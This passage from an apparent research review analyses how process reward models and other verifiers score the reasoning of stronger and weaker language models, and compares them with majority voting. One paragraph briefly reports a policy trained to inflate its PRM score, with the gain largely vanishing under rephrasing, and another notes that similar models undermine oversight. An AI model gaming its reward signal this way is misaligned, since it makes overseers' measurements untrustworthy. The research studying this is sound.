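Other results count against the hypothesis more directly. Li and colleagues' s1K policy solved about 40% of OlympiadBench and s1K-eval with one sample, which should leave many problems in the useful range, yet voting beat the PRM by 4.7 to 8.2 points. In Chen and colleagues' programming tests, the PRM's gain on LiveCodeBench was smaller with the stronger policy, even though voting still failed on most problems. Feng and colleagues found that external PRMs gave reasoning models little or no benefit over voting, even on competition problems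 that the models often failed.

So far, there is better evidence that the opportunity for a PRM to help shifts as policies get stronger than that the PRM's advantage shifts with it. These failures don't rule out a PRM that could keep up with a stronger policy, because the PRMs in the last three studies weren't trained on solutions from the policies they scored. Snell and colleagues avoided that problem, but they tested only one policy and didn't compare their PRM with plain voting at each level of difficulty. A direct test would train a PRM on each policy's own solutions, group the problems by how often that policy solves them, and compare weighted voting with plain voting in each group.

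## Why the errors of stronger models are harder to catch

In several of the comparisons so far, the same PRM removed a smaller share of a stronger policy's errors than of a weaker one's. Some of this difference may come from problems for which the stronger policy never sampled a correct solution. The mistakes may also change as policies improve, so that a verifier accepts more of them. Testing this second explanation requires measuring separately how often a verifier accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones.

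### Acceptance rates and the value of filtering

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions it rejects.

Suppose each of a policy's solutions is correct with probability p, and the user keeps only the ones the verifier accepts. Correct accepted solutions make up p·TPR of everything the policy writes, and wrong accepted solutions make up (1 − p)(1 − TNR). The accuracy of the accepted solutions is therefore:

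p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

Filtering with a verifier multiplies the odds that a solution is correct, initially p / (1 − p), by TPR / (1 − TNR). If the verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, this multiplier is 1 and filtering doesn't improve the odds, however high the TPR.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same formula and call the improvement over p the "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 policy-verifier pairs by having the policy make up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted a solution. The formula predicted the real gains well, and more accurately with ten attempts than with three. These gains are over a single sample, not over majority voting.

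### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues used fifteen models both as policies and as verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in college-level knowledge and 901 in natural-language reasoning. Each verifier read a problem and one complete solution, without the reference answer. It then wrote an explanation and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

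Strong and weak policies fail on different problems, so comparing their TNRs directly would reflect differences in the problems as well as in the mistakes. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured TNR only on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution per policy, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The share of wrong solutions rejected (TNR) fell as policies got stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. The share of correct solutions accepted (TPR) was already mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly with stronger policies.

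Problem difficulty affected TPR much more. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which goes wrong when the problem is too hard for them. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. For example, on the problem about two bags of coloured balls that Lightman and colleagues' PRM had also misjudged, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected a solution that gave the correct 1/3.

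### How much of the gain disappears

The following example uses the two TNRs that Zhou and colleagues measured. The pass rates and TPRs are assumptions.

| Case | p | TPR | TNR | Accuracy of accepted solutions | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 50% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 72.6% | 22.6 | 45% |
| Strong policy | 80% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 82.1% | 2.1 | 10% |
| Strong policy with errors that are easy to catch | 80% | 0.95 | 0.68 | 92.2% | 12.2 | 61% |
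| Weak policy with errors that are hard to catch | 50% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 53.4% | 3.4 | 7% |

The gain falls by 20.5 points between the weak policy and the strong one. If the true negative rate (TNR) had stayed at 0.68, the strong policy would still have gained 12.2 points. By this estimate, about half of the fall comes from the strong policy making fewer errors, and about half from a smaller share of those errors being caught.

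But that split depends on the order of the comparison. In the last row, the pass rate stays at 50% and only the verifier's rates change, and the gain drops to 3.4 points, so worse detection alone is enough to remove most of the gain. Worse detection also explains the whole decline in the share of errors removed, because that share would have risen from 45% to 61% if the strong policy's errors had been as easy to catch as the weak policy's.

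The example agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that weak-to-medium policies gain the most, because those policies make many errors that the verifier, GPT-4o, can detect. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points afterwards. This was one of the better results, as filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of policies across all the mathematics problems.

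On the same 181 problems, filtering raised Qwen3-4B's score from 93.8% to 95.4%. This gain was only 1.6 points, but it removed about a quarter of the errors and was enough to match GPT-4o's score when it solved the problems itself (95.2%).

A better verifier may not make up for the harder errors. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, GPT-4o's lead narrowed as the policies got stronger. With the strongest policies, neither verifier added more than about ten points at any level of difficulty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can't infer from these results what a current frontier model could do.

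### Slips and coherent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues think weak policies tend to make errors that are easy to see, such as self-contradictions. A strong policy is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

They illustrate this with a problem that asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the sum is even if both numbers are 2 (1 chance in 36) or both are odd (25 chances in 36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

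Llama-3.1-8B identified the cases correctly, but then added in the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this solution and worked out the correct answer, 13/18, itself. GPT-4o, as the policy, wrote that both numbers must be odd, which overlooks 2 + 2. The rest of its solution followed correctly from that mistake and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the same problem when judging Llama's. A verifier that can solve a problem can therefore still miss a mistake in another model's solution.

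To check whether this happens more widely, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search the policies' wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Stronger policies made fewer of these errors.

This supports their account, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model. If fluent writing makes slips harder for language models to detect, GPT-4.1-mini would find fewer slips in strong policies' solutions even if the true number were the same. The check also doesn't show that surface errors cause verifiers to reject solutions. A better test would compare the TNR on a single policy's wrong solutions that contain surface errors with the TNR on those that don't.

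### Errors that resemble the verifier's own

Similarity between models could produce the same pattern. Lu and colleagues measured the similarity of different models' solutions and found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions from policies whose solutions resemble their own. When the policy and verifier came from different families, filtering helped less when the two were more similar.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this. So a strong verifier may miss a strong policy's errors because it would have made them too.

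The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 could be partly due to similarity between verifier and policy, since a Qwen model judged a Llama policy in the first case and another Qwen policy in the second. Similarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because TNR also fell for nearly all the verifiers from other families. Gan and colleagues' comparison is also evidence against this explanation, because their Qwen-based PRM worked better on a Qwen policy than on a similarly accurate Llama one.

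A policy may also catch its easier errors itself and leave the harder ones. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek-R1 family's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. They use this to explain why Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain so little from judging their own solutions.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

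Some of the undetected errors attributed to a strong policy may be flaws in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues examined fifteen older benchmarks, including GSM8K, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). On most of them, more than half of the apparent failures came from mistaken reference answers or badly written questions.

Using the same problems for every policy doesn't remove this bias. Suppose a reference answer is wrong and a strong policy finds the true answer. The grader marks it wrong, but a good verifier accepts it, which lowers the TNR. A weak policy is more likely to give an answer that really is wrong, which the verifier rejects.

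This could explain some of the decline, but probably not most of it. If the verifier caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's real errors, the measured TNR would fall to 17% only if 75% of the solutions marked wrong were actually correct. Zhou and colleagues also rechecked answers that their main grading program had marked wrong. This should have caught correct answers in an unusual format, but not mistakes in the answer key.

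### Reasoning models and larger verifiers

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, in which the models write a long chain of thought before the verdict. The TNR of these verifiers still fell as the policies got stronger, although the decline seems to have been milder. They caught errors more often on easier problems than on harder ones, which the ordinary verifiers had not consistently done.

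The trend also held on mathematics with Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times as large as any of the other open models. The trend therefore doesn't seem to be limited to small verifiers or short explanations.

These experiments used reasoning models only to judge solutions. The fifteen policies that wrote the solutions were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and the Qwen3 ones ran with thinking mode off. The study therefore doesn't show that the errors of a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 are even harder to catch.

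### Whether checking steps avoids the problem

The main objection to applying these results to PRMs is that Zhou and colleagues' verifiers judged whole solutions. GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem contains one false claim surrounded by sound arithmetic. A verifier that gives a single verdict can miss that claim because the rest looks right. A discriminative PRM scores the step containing the claim before it reads the steps that follow. If the solution's score is its lowest step score, a low score for that step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

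A PRM also gives graded scores. It might score a coherent wrong solution 0.90 and a correct one 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, it would accept both, which would lower its TNR, but best-of-N would still choose the correct one. A low TNR therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is useless for ranking solutions.

Judging steps gives a verifier more chances to reject a correct solution. If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, discarding every solution with a flagged step will reject 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 33% of correct twenty-step ones. Some errors also don't belong to any one step. For example, a proof may leave out a case even though every statement in it is true.

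Indirect evidence suggests that step checkers have similar weaknesses. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to grade solutions step by step, it still caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions if they came from stronger models, although it gave only one verdict per solution. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests verifiers on AI agents that use tools, reports that models better at judging whole attempts also tend to be better at judging individual steps.

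PRMs can also be sensitive to wording. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment in which a policy was trained with reinforcement learning to raise its PRM score. When the experimenters rephrased its responses, 43% of the score gain disappeared. A policy trained this way is an extreme case, but the result suggests that good writing can raise step scores without better reasoning.

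Final answers are also a poor standard for judging step checkers. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct whenever its answer was right. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with right answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. No policy had a notably higher rate than the others. Rejecting a solution with a wrong step is correct but lowers a PRM's TPR by Zhou and colleagues' measure if the answer is right, so some of the rejections that count against PRMs on hard problems may be justified.

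### Step labels for stronger policies

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Human annotators spent over 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent Olympiad-level competitions, and most required open-ended answers such as proofs. Because the annotators judged the reasoning itself, a mistaken answer key is much less of a concern here.

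Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three policies, with 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. When the three models judged one another's steps, Claude's errors were the easiest for all of them to catch. The pattern Zhou and colleagues found for whole solutions therefore seems to extend to steps.

The stronger model's errors weren't always harder to catch, though. GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct than Gemini did, but Gemini's wrong steps were the hardest to catch, even for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also better at finding its own mistakes than Gemini's, which counts against similarity between the checking model and the writing model as the main explanation. Three policies are too few to separate the effect of a model's strength from that of its style.

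The labelling rules may also exaggerate the difference. Pandit and colleagues count every step that builds on an error as wrong, so a verifier that finds an early mistake can get credit for rejecting many later steps. Claude wrote the longest solutions, so verifiers may have gained the most from this rule when checking its work.

They also tested 29 verifiers on all the tasks. The table gives the results for four of them, including the 72-billion-parameter PRM that Feng and colleagues used.

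| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) | Wrong solutions rejected | Wrong solutions with the first error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 62.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 78.0% | 28.0% |

The PRM rejects 78% of the wrong solutions, which looks respectable until one sees that it locates the first error in only 28% of them. Many of its rejections are probably right by accident. It flags about one correct step in ten, and the solutions average about nine steps. If those false alarms were spread evenly, they would lead it to reject about 63% of solutions even if it never recognised an error. (The PRM's percentages fit a set of 18 correct and 82 wrong solutions, so they seem to cover only half of the benchmark.)

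This PRM's F1 score at finding the first error falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Stronger policies can't account for the whole drop, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems, more proofs and a stricter standard of justification. But judging individual steps clearly isn't enough for the PRM to avoid the problem. GPT-5 judged the same kind of steps far more accurately, so a strong enough verifier can detect most of these errors.

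## Reasoning models: process reward models against majority voting

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are stronger than the instruction-tuned models that made up most of the policies discussed so far, and they recheck their own steps as they write. If PRMs help less as policies improve, the effect should be clear in these models. Feng and colleagues tested two of them in May 2025 and concluded that existing PRMs give them "little to no benefit". The DeepSeek team had also reported no significant gains from PRMs in developing R1.

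### The reranking experiment

Feng and colleagues took up to 64 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on AIME24, AIME25 and CNMO24, a Chinese high-school olympiad. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored each solution by its worst step, and best-of-N kept the solution with the highest score. The table converts the results for 64 samples into numbers of problems solved. (The CNMO24 percentages fit a set of 18 problems.)

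| Policy | Test | Problems | One sample | Majority voting | External PRM | Policy scores its own solutions | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME24 | 30 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME25 | 30 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | CNMO24 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME24 | 30 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME25 | 30 | 19 | 23 | 23 | 25 | 28 |
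| DeepSeek-R1 | CNMO24 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

The PRM ties with majority voting in all six rows. Its scores do contain information, since over the three tests it solves eight more problems than a single sample from QwQ-32B and seven more than a single sample from R1. But voting solves just as many without a 72-billion-parameter verifier.

A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the ties. Across the six rows, there were 17 cases in which a correct solution was available but majority voting didn't select it, including five for QwQ-32B on AIME25, yet the PRM's net gain was zero.

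These cases are difficult, though. Feng and colleagues report that four of the hardest AIME25 problems QwQ-32B could solve had only one, two, three and four correct solutions, respectively, among the 64. Best-of-N succeeds on such a problem only if the PRM scores a correct solution above about sixty wrong ones. Some of the correct solutions may also be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

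### What thirty problems can show

If the 30 problems on an AIME exam were drawn at random from a large pool of similar problems, a score near 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 points. A difference of one or two problems (3.3 points each) between separate AIME scores could therefore easily be due to chance.

Two methods tested on the same problems can be compared more precisely, because only the problems where they disagree matter. Even so, a sign test at the usual 5% level needs at least six disagreements, all in favour of the same method, because five out of five would happen by chance about 6% of the time. On AIME25, a perfect selector would have solved 28 problems and voting solved 23, so even perfect selection wouldn't have produced a statistically significant gain.

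The six rows are more informative together. If the PRM had a one-in-three chance of correcting each of the 17 cases and never made a right answer wrong, the chance of it correcting none would be (2/3)¹⁷, or about 0.1%. The true figure is higher because both policies worked on the same problems, but a PRM that captured a third of the headroom without losing any right answers would probably have shown some gain. With a one-in-ten chance per case, it would correct none about 17% of the time. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a large benefit and weak evidence against a small one.

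It is also weak evidence that PRMs do worse than voting. According to the abstract, current PRMs "underperform simple baselines like majority voting". In 24 comparisons (two policies, three tests and sample sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64), the PRM ties with voting in 17, wins in two and loses in five. Each win or loss appears to be by a single problem, assuming that one CNMO24 score of 76.7%, which no whole number out of 18 gives, should be 77.8%. The body of the paper describes the PRM as "comparable to or slightly worse than" voting, which is closer to the results.

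The results at smaller sample sizes call for particular caution. With eight samples from QwQ-32B on AIME25, voting scores 76.7%, but pass@8 is only 73.3%. Voting can't choose a correct answer that none of the samples contains, so the two figures must come from different samples or one of them is wrong. The accompanying text also gives the PRM's score on this test as 76.7% at every sample size, but the table has 73.3% at 8 and 16 samples.

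### Larger tests of the same comparison

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a newer policy on more problems. Yu, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 260 problems from six mathematics contests. The table adds up their results across the contests for voting and two of the PRMs.

| Selection method | 5 samples | 10 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
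| Majority voting | 111 | 108 | 122 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 106 | 112 | 113 | 119 |
| EurusPRM | 111 | 107 | 122 | 127 |
| pass@N | 131 | 148 | 161 | 168 |

A single sample solved 107 problems. With 32 samples, majority voting solved 124, and a perfect selector could have solved 168. EurusPRM solved 127, only three more than voting, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B solved 119. The other five reward models in the comparison also did worse than voting, including ReasonFlux-PRM, which its developers designed for long chains of thought. Math-Shepherd solved 105, one more than choosing a solution at random.

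This supports Feng and colleagues' result on more than three times as many problems. It also shows that the failure isn't limited to policies that solve nearly everything, because Qwen3-8B failed on more than half of these problems with one sample. However, Yu and colleagues stopped every solution at 10,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. A solution cut off before it reaches an answer can't affect the vote, but a PRM might still give it the highest score. Some of the PRMs' losses may therefore come from the token limit.

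*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) reports a larger deficit against majority voting for the same 72-billion-parameter PRM that Feng and colleagues used. The test covers only hard MATH problems that the policy got wrong in at least two of ten attempts. The reported percentages are consistent with 59 problems for QwQ-32B and 97 for DeepSeek-32B, which was distilled from the larger R1.

| Selection from ten samples | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-32B |
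|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| PRM, best-of-N | 57.6% | 63.9% |
| PRM, weighted voting | 55.9% | 62.9% |

The gaps look bigger partly because the test excludes problems that the policies nearly always solve, on which all three methods would do well. Even so, best-of-N loses by eight problems with QwQ-32B and sixteen with DeepSeek-32B, and these gaps are less likely to be noise than a one-problem difference.

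Weighted voting usually protects against a single overrated solution, so it is surprising that it did no better than best-of-N. The likely reason is that this experiment multiplied the step scores. If every step scores 0.99, a 100-step solution gets 0.37 and a 400-step solution gets 0.018. The shorter solution's vote then counts about twenty times as much, although the PRM scored its steps no higher. At 0.95 per step, the ratio would be in the millions. A few short solutions can therefore decide the vote. Feng and colleagues avoided this by using the lowest step score, which may be one reason their PRM tied with voting instead of losing badly.

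Rating a solution by its lowest step score has its own weakness with reasoning models, which often try an approach that fails and then backtrack. If the PRM scores the failed attempt as an error, the whole solution gets a low score even though the policy later corrected the error.

Majority voting isn't available for every task, and where it isn't, a PRM can be useful without beating it. The same study used the PRM to choose among ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. With QwQ-32B as the policy, the PRM's choices solved 50.9% of a set of difficult problems, against 42.1% for an outcome reward model. The outcome model was general-purpose, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels.

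### Reasoning models as judges of steps

Feng and colleagues suggest that the ties occur because training a model to solve problems also teaches it to judge steps. They prompted reasoning models to act as generative PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in someone else's solution.

| Model checking the steps | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
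| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 |

QwQ-32B and R1 beat the best trained PRM by about five points, though some of the lead may come from the extra computation they use to write out their checking. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned by imitating R1's solutions, scores 27 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. So a model can acquire much of this checking ability without being trained with reinforcement learning itself.

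To see how the ability develops, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with rewards based only on final answers. The model's ProcessBench F1 rose along with its accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, faster than accuracy did. They take this to mean that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it can reliably produce it.

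Part of the early rise in F1 could come from the model learning to answer in the required form, without any improvement in judgement. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so it may give unusable verdicts or accept nearly everything, which keeps its F1 low. Learning the form is less likely to explain the later gains on the Olympiad-level problems, where F1 kept rising while accuracy fluctuated.

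Feng and colleagues also compared how well each model judges problems it can solve with how well it judges problems it can't. The percentages below come from their counts over all 3,400 ProcessBench cases.

| Model | Correct judgements on problems it solves | Correct judgements on problems it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |
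| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |

The paper uses the difference between the columns as evidence that solving and judging are linked. The link is statistically significant for every model, but it doesn't show that one ability produces the other, because difficult problems are usually harder both to solve and to check. The reasoning models also judge well on problems they can't solve. QwQ-32B is correct in 72% of these cases, so it must be doing more than working out the answer and comparing.

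A test that gave the models their own solutions as a reference supports the same conclusion. The reference raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 45.1 to 63.9 (its score without a reference is slightly lower here than in the main comparison). R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved by only 2.6 points, while QwQ-32B lost 0.7 and R1 lost 2.4. The reasoning models presumably already do whatever solving they need while they check.

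### Whether the policy can replace the PRM

If a reasoning model is a better judge than the PRM, it should also be better at choosing among its own solutions. Feng and colleagues tested this method, which they call Self-PRM. In the same 24 comparisons as before, Self-PRM beats voting in 13, by one or two problems each time, and ties in the other 11. At 64 samples, it recovers a net four of the 17 cases in which voting missed a correct answer among the samples, compared with none for the external PRM.

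Self-PRM has a better record than the external PRM, but the 24 comparisons reuse the same problems and probably many of the same solutions, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate tests. Self-PRM also takes a lot of computation if the policy has to reason at length about each of 64 solutions. Using the same computation for more votes might not help, though, because majority voting scored the same with 32 samples as with 64.

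Self-PRM works poorly on the hardest problems. On one CNMO24 problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those were correct. R1 accepted 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, and ten were correct. Feng and colleagues see this as a sign that stronger models evaluate themselves more reliably.

But precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, depends heavily on how many of the solutions being judged are correct. QwQ-32B wrote three correct solutions to this problem, or 4.7% of its 64, and its precision was 3.6%. R1 wrote 19, or 29.7%, and its precision was 25.6%. Accepting solutions at random would have given both models slightly higher precision on average.

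The totals for all the hard problems in their analysis, including this one, allow a fairer comparison:

| Policy judging itself | Solutions that were correct | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, 12 problems | 18 of 768 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 168 of 750 (22%) | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 problems | 107 of 896 | 37 of 107 (35%) | 165 of 789 (21%) | 18% |

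R1's precision is about five times as high as QwQ-32B's, mostly because R1 wrote more correct solutions. R1 accepts correct solutions at nearly the same rate as QwQ-32B, and wrong solutions at nearly the same rate too. R1's acceptance rate for correct solutions depends heavily on one AIME25 problem, where 34 of its 64 solutions were correct and it accepted only one of those 34. Without that problem the rate is 49%, which would make R1 a somewhat better judge than QwQ-32B, but QwQ-32B wrote too few correct solutions to be sure.

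Low precision is also hard to avoid when correct solutions are rare. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, QwQ-32B accepts 83.8% of correct solutions and locates the first error in 71.1% of wrong ones. If it accepted its own correct solutions and rejected its own wrong ones at those rates, then given 64 solutions of which three were correct, it would accept on average 2.5 correct ones and nearly 18 wrong ones, a precision of about 12%. So a checker can score well on a benchmark with many correct solutions and still be unable to identify a rare correct one.

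Feng and colleagues' results call into question the need for a separately trained PRM, but they don't show that step-level judgement has become unnecessary. In Self-PRM, the policy itself still judges steps. A reasoning model may also do this during generation, when it backtracks to correct an error.

A drawback of having the policy judge its own reasoning is that the remaining errors are ones it already missed while writing. A separate checker could in principle catch different errors, but the external PRM in this experiment didn't do so often enough to improve on majority voting.

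The experiments also do not establish that self-checking made the PRM redundant, because QwQ-32B and R1 differ from earlier policies in accuracy, solution length and writing style as well as in self-checking.

### Learned scorers that beat voting

TrajSelector, a scorer by Yu and colleagues, uses the hidden states of the policy, Qwen3-8B, without prompting it to judge solutions. Hidden states are the internal numbers from which the model predicts its next token. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters turns the hidden state at the end of each step into a step score, and the average of the step scores is the solution's score.

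On the 260 contest problems, TrajSelector solved 121, 124, 130 and 137 with 5, 10, 16 and 32 samples, respectively. It beat majority voting by 8 to 16 problems at each sample count. At 32 samples, the gain was 13 problems, or 30% of the headroom. A method that includes step scoring can therefore beat voting for this reasoning model.

Labels for individual steps can't explain TrajSelector's advantage, however. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 134,000 of Qwen3-8B's own solutions and gave every step the label of the final answer. Because wrong solutions can contain sound steps and right solutions can contain unsound ones, the scorer can assign part of its probability to a third, "buffer" class that counts as neither right nor wrong. TrajSelector thus scores steps like a PRM but is trained on final-answer labels like an ORM. Unlike the PRMs it beat, it was also trained on solutions from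 the same model it judged, under the same 10,000-token limit.

*Chronos* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that is even further from checking steps. At each token, it measures how strongly the policy prefers its top choice by taking the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens. This value is high when one token has almost all the probability and the others have very little. A small network takes the values for the last 2,048 tokens and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It uses patterns over short and long stretches instead of averaging the whole series.

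The network learned from solutions to AIME problems from 2000 to 2023, with labels based only on final answers. To choose an answer, Chronos scores 128 solutions, keeps the top tenth and takes a weighted vote among them. The table shows averages over AIME25, HMMT25 (from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) and a sample of GPQA-Diamond questions.

| Policy | One sample | Majority voting | Chronos | Points gained over voting | Share of voting's errors removed |
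|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 19.4% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 7.7 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 64.0% | 72.7% | 77.4% | 4.7 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 64.9% | 73.5% | 78.7% | 5.1 | 19% |

The weakest policy gains the most points, but selection removes a larger share of the two stronger policies' errors. By that second measure, selection is no less useful for stronger policies, at least with this scorer.

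Chronos's lead over voting varies a good deal. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Chronos scores 74.4% on HMMT25 and voting scores 60.6%, a difference of about four questions, while on AIME25 both score 86.7%. Each test has only 30 questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection 16 times with different subsets of a pool of 512 solutions per question, which reduces the noise from sampling solutions but not from having so few questions. Still, Chronos beat voting in eight of the nine combinations of policy and test and tied in the other.

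Chronos isn't a PRM, because it doesn't read the solution or score its steps. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it could give a high score to a wrong solution if the policy's confidence followed the pattern typical of correct ones. Chronos also needs the policy's token probabilities, and TrajSelector needs the policy's hidden states. Users can't get these from many commercial models, whereas an external PRM needs only the text.

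Both scorers beat majority voting where off-the-shelf PRMs mostly fail to, so those PRMs are missing information that could improve selection. Neither result shows whether a PRM trained on human step labels for a reasoning model's own solutions would also use that information.

### A stronger voting baseline

Majority voting can also be improved without training a verifier on labelled solutions. Longer solutions from reasoning models are less likely to be correct, perhaps because the model gets stuck or accumulates errors. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights votes by solution length.

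Each vote starts with a weight of 1 / (1 + eˡ), where l is the solution's length in standard deviations above or below an average taken from the first question. A solution one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73, and one that is one standard deviation longer gets 0.27. Suppose five solutions of the longer length give a wrong answer and three of the shorter length give the right answer. The wrong answer wins by 5 to 3 under plain voting, but the right answer wins by 2.19 to 1.35 under length weighting.

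The method then adjusts the curve as it goes through the test. It treats the majority answer to each question as correct, fits the curve's two parameters to the lengths of the solutions that agree and disagree with that answer, and votes again with the new weights. The adjustment needs no answer key and takes almost no computation.

The table shows the results for QwQ-32B with ten samples per problem, averaged over many subsets of 20 solutions.

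| Test | Majority voting | Length-weighted voting | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 87.4% | 88.7% | 1.3 |
| AIME25 | 76.9% | 78.2% | 1.3 |
| HMMT25 | 52.8% | 55.7% | 2.9 |

These gains are small, and each test has only 30 problems. With four samples, the gains are less consistent. QwQ-32B improved on AIME24 and the second half of AIME25 but got slightly worse on the first half and on GPQA-Diamond. With another reasoning model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, length-weighted voting scored 79.4% on the second half of AIME25, compared with 93.3% for plain voting. That half has only 15 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

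Length is useful for weighting votes, but it is a poor way to choose a solution on its own. In the experiment on hard MATH problems, QwQ-32B's shortest solution was right 55.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for voting. Voting weighted by the product of the PRM's step scores had exactly the same accuracy. Multiplying the scores favours short solutions, so the PRM's scores may have mostly measured length, though the match could be a coincidence.

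A PRM could also beat plain voting by favouring short solutions. With a reasoning model, a gain of a point or two might come from length alone rather than from recognising errors. Comparing the PRM with length-weighted voting on the same samples would help separate these explanations.

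## Verifiers that are out of date or weaker than the model

The PRMs that failed to beat voting on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were trained on the short solutions of earlier models. PRMs may therefore be out of date, in which case retraining would restore their advantage. This would be distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from its training data. For a PRM, the shift can be in how the policy writes, the subject of the problems, or the kinds of mistake the policy makes. A PRM can also be weaker than the policy, which new training data won't necessarily fix.

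### Why long reasoning breaks step labels

Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, so a correct solution can contain a wrong step. For example, a model asked how many divisors 360 has might multiply the exponents in the prime factorization of 360 and get 6. It might then list seven divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8), which rules out 6, and start again to reach the correct answer, 24.

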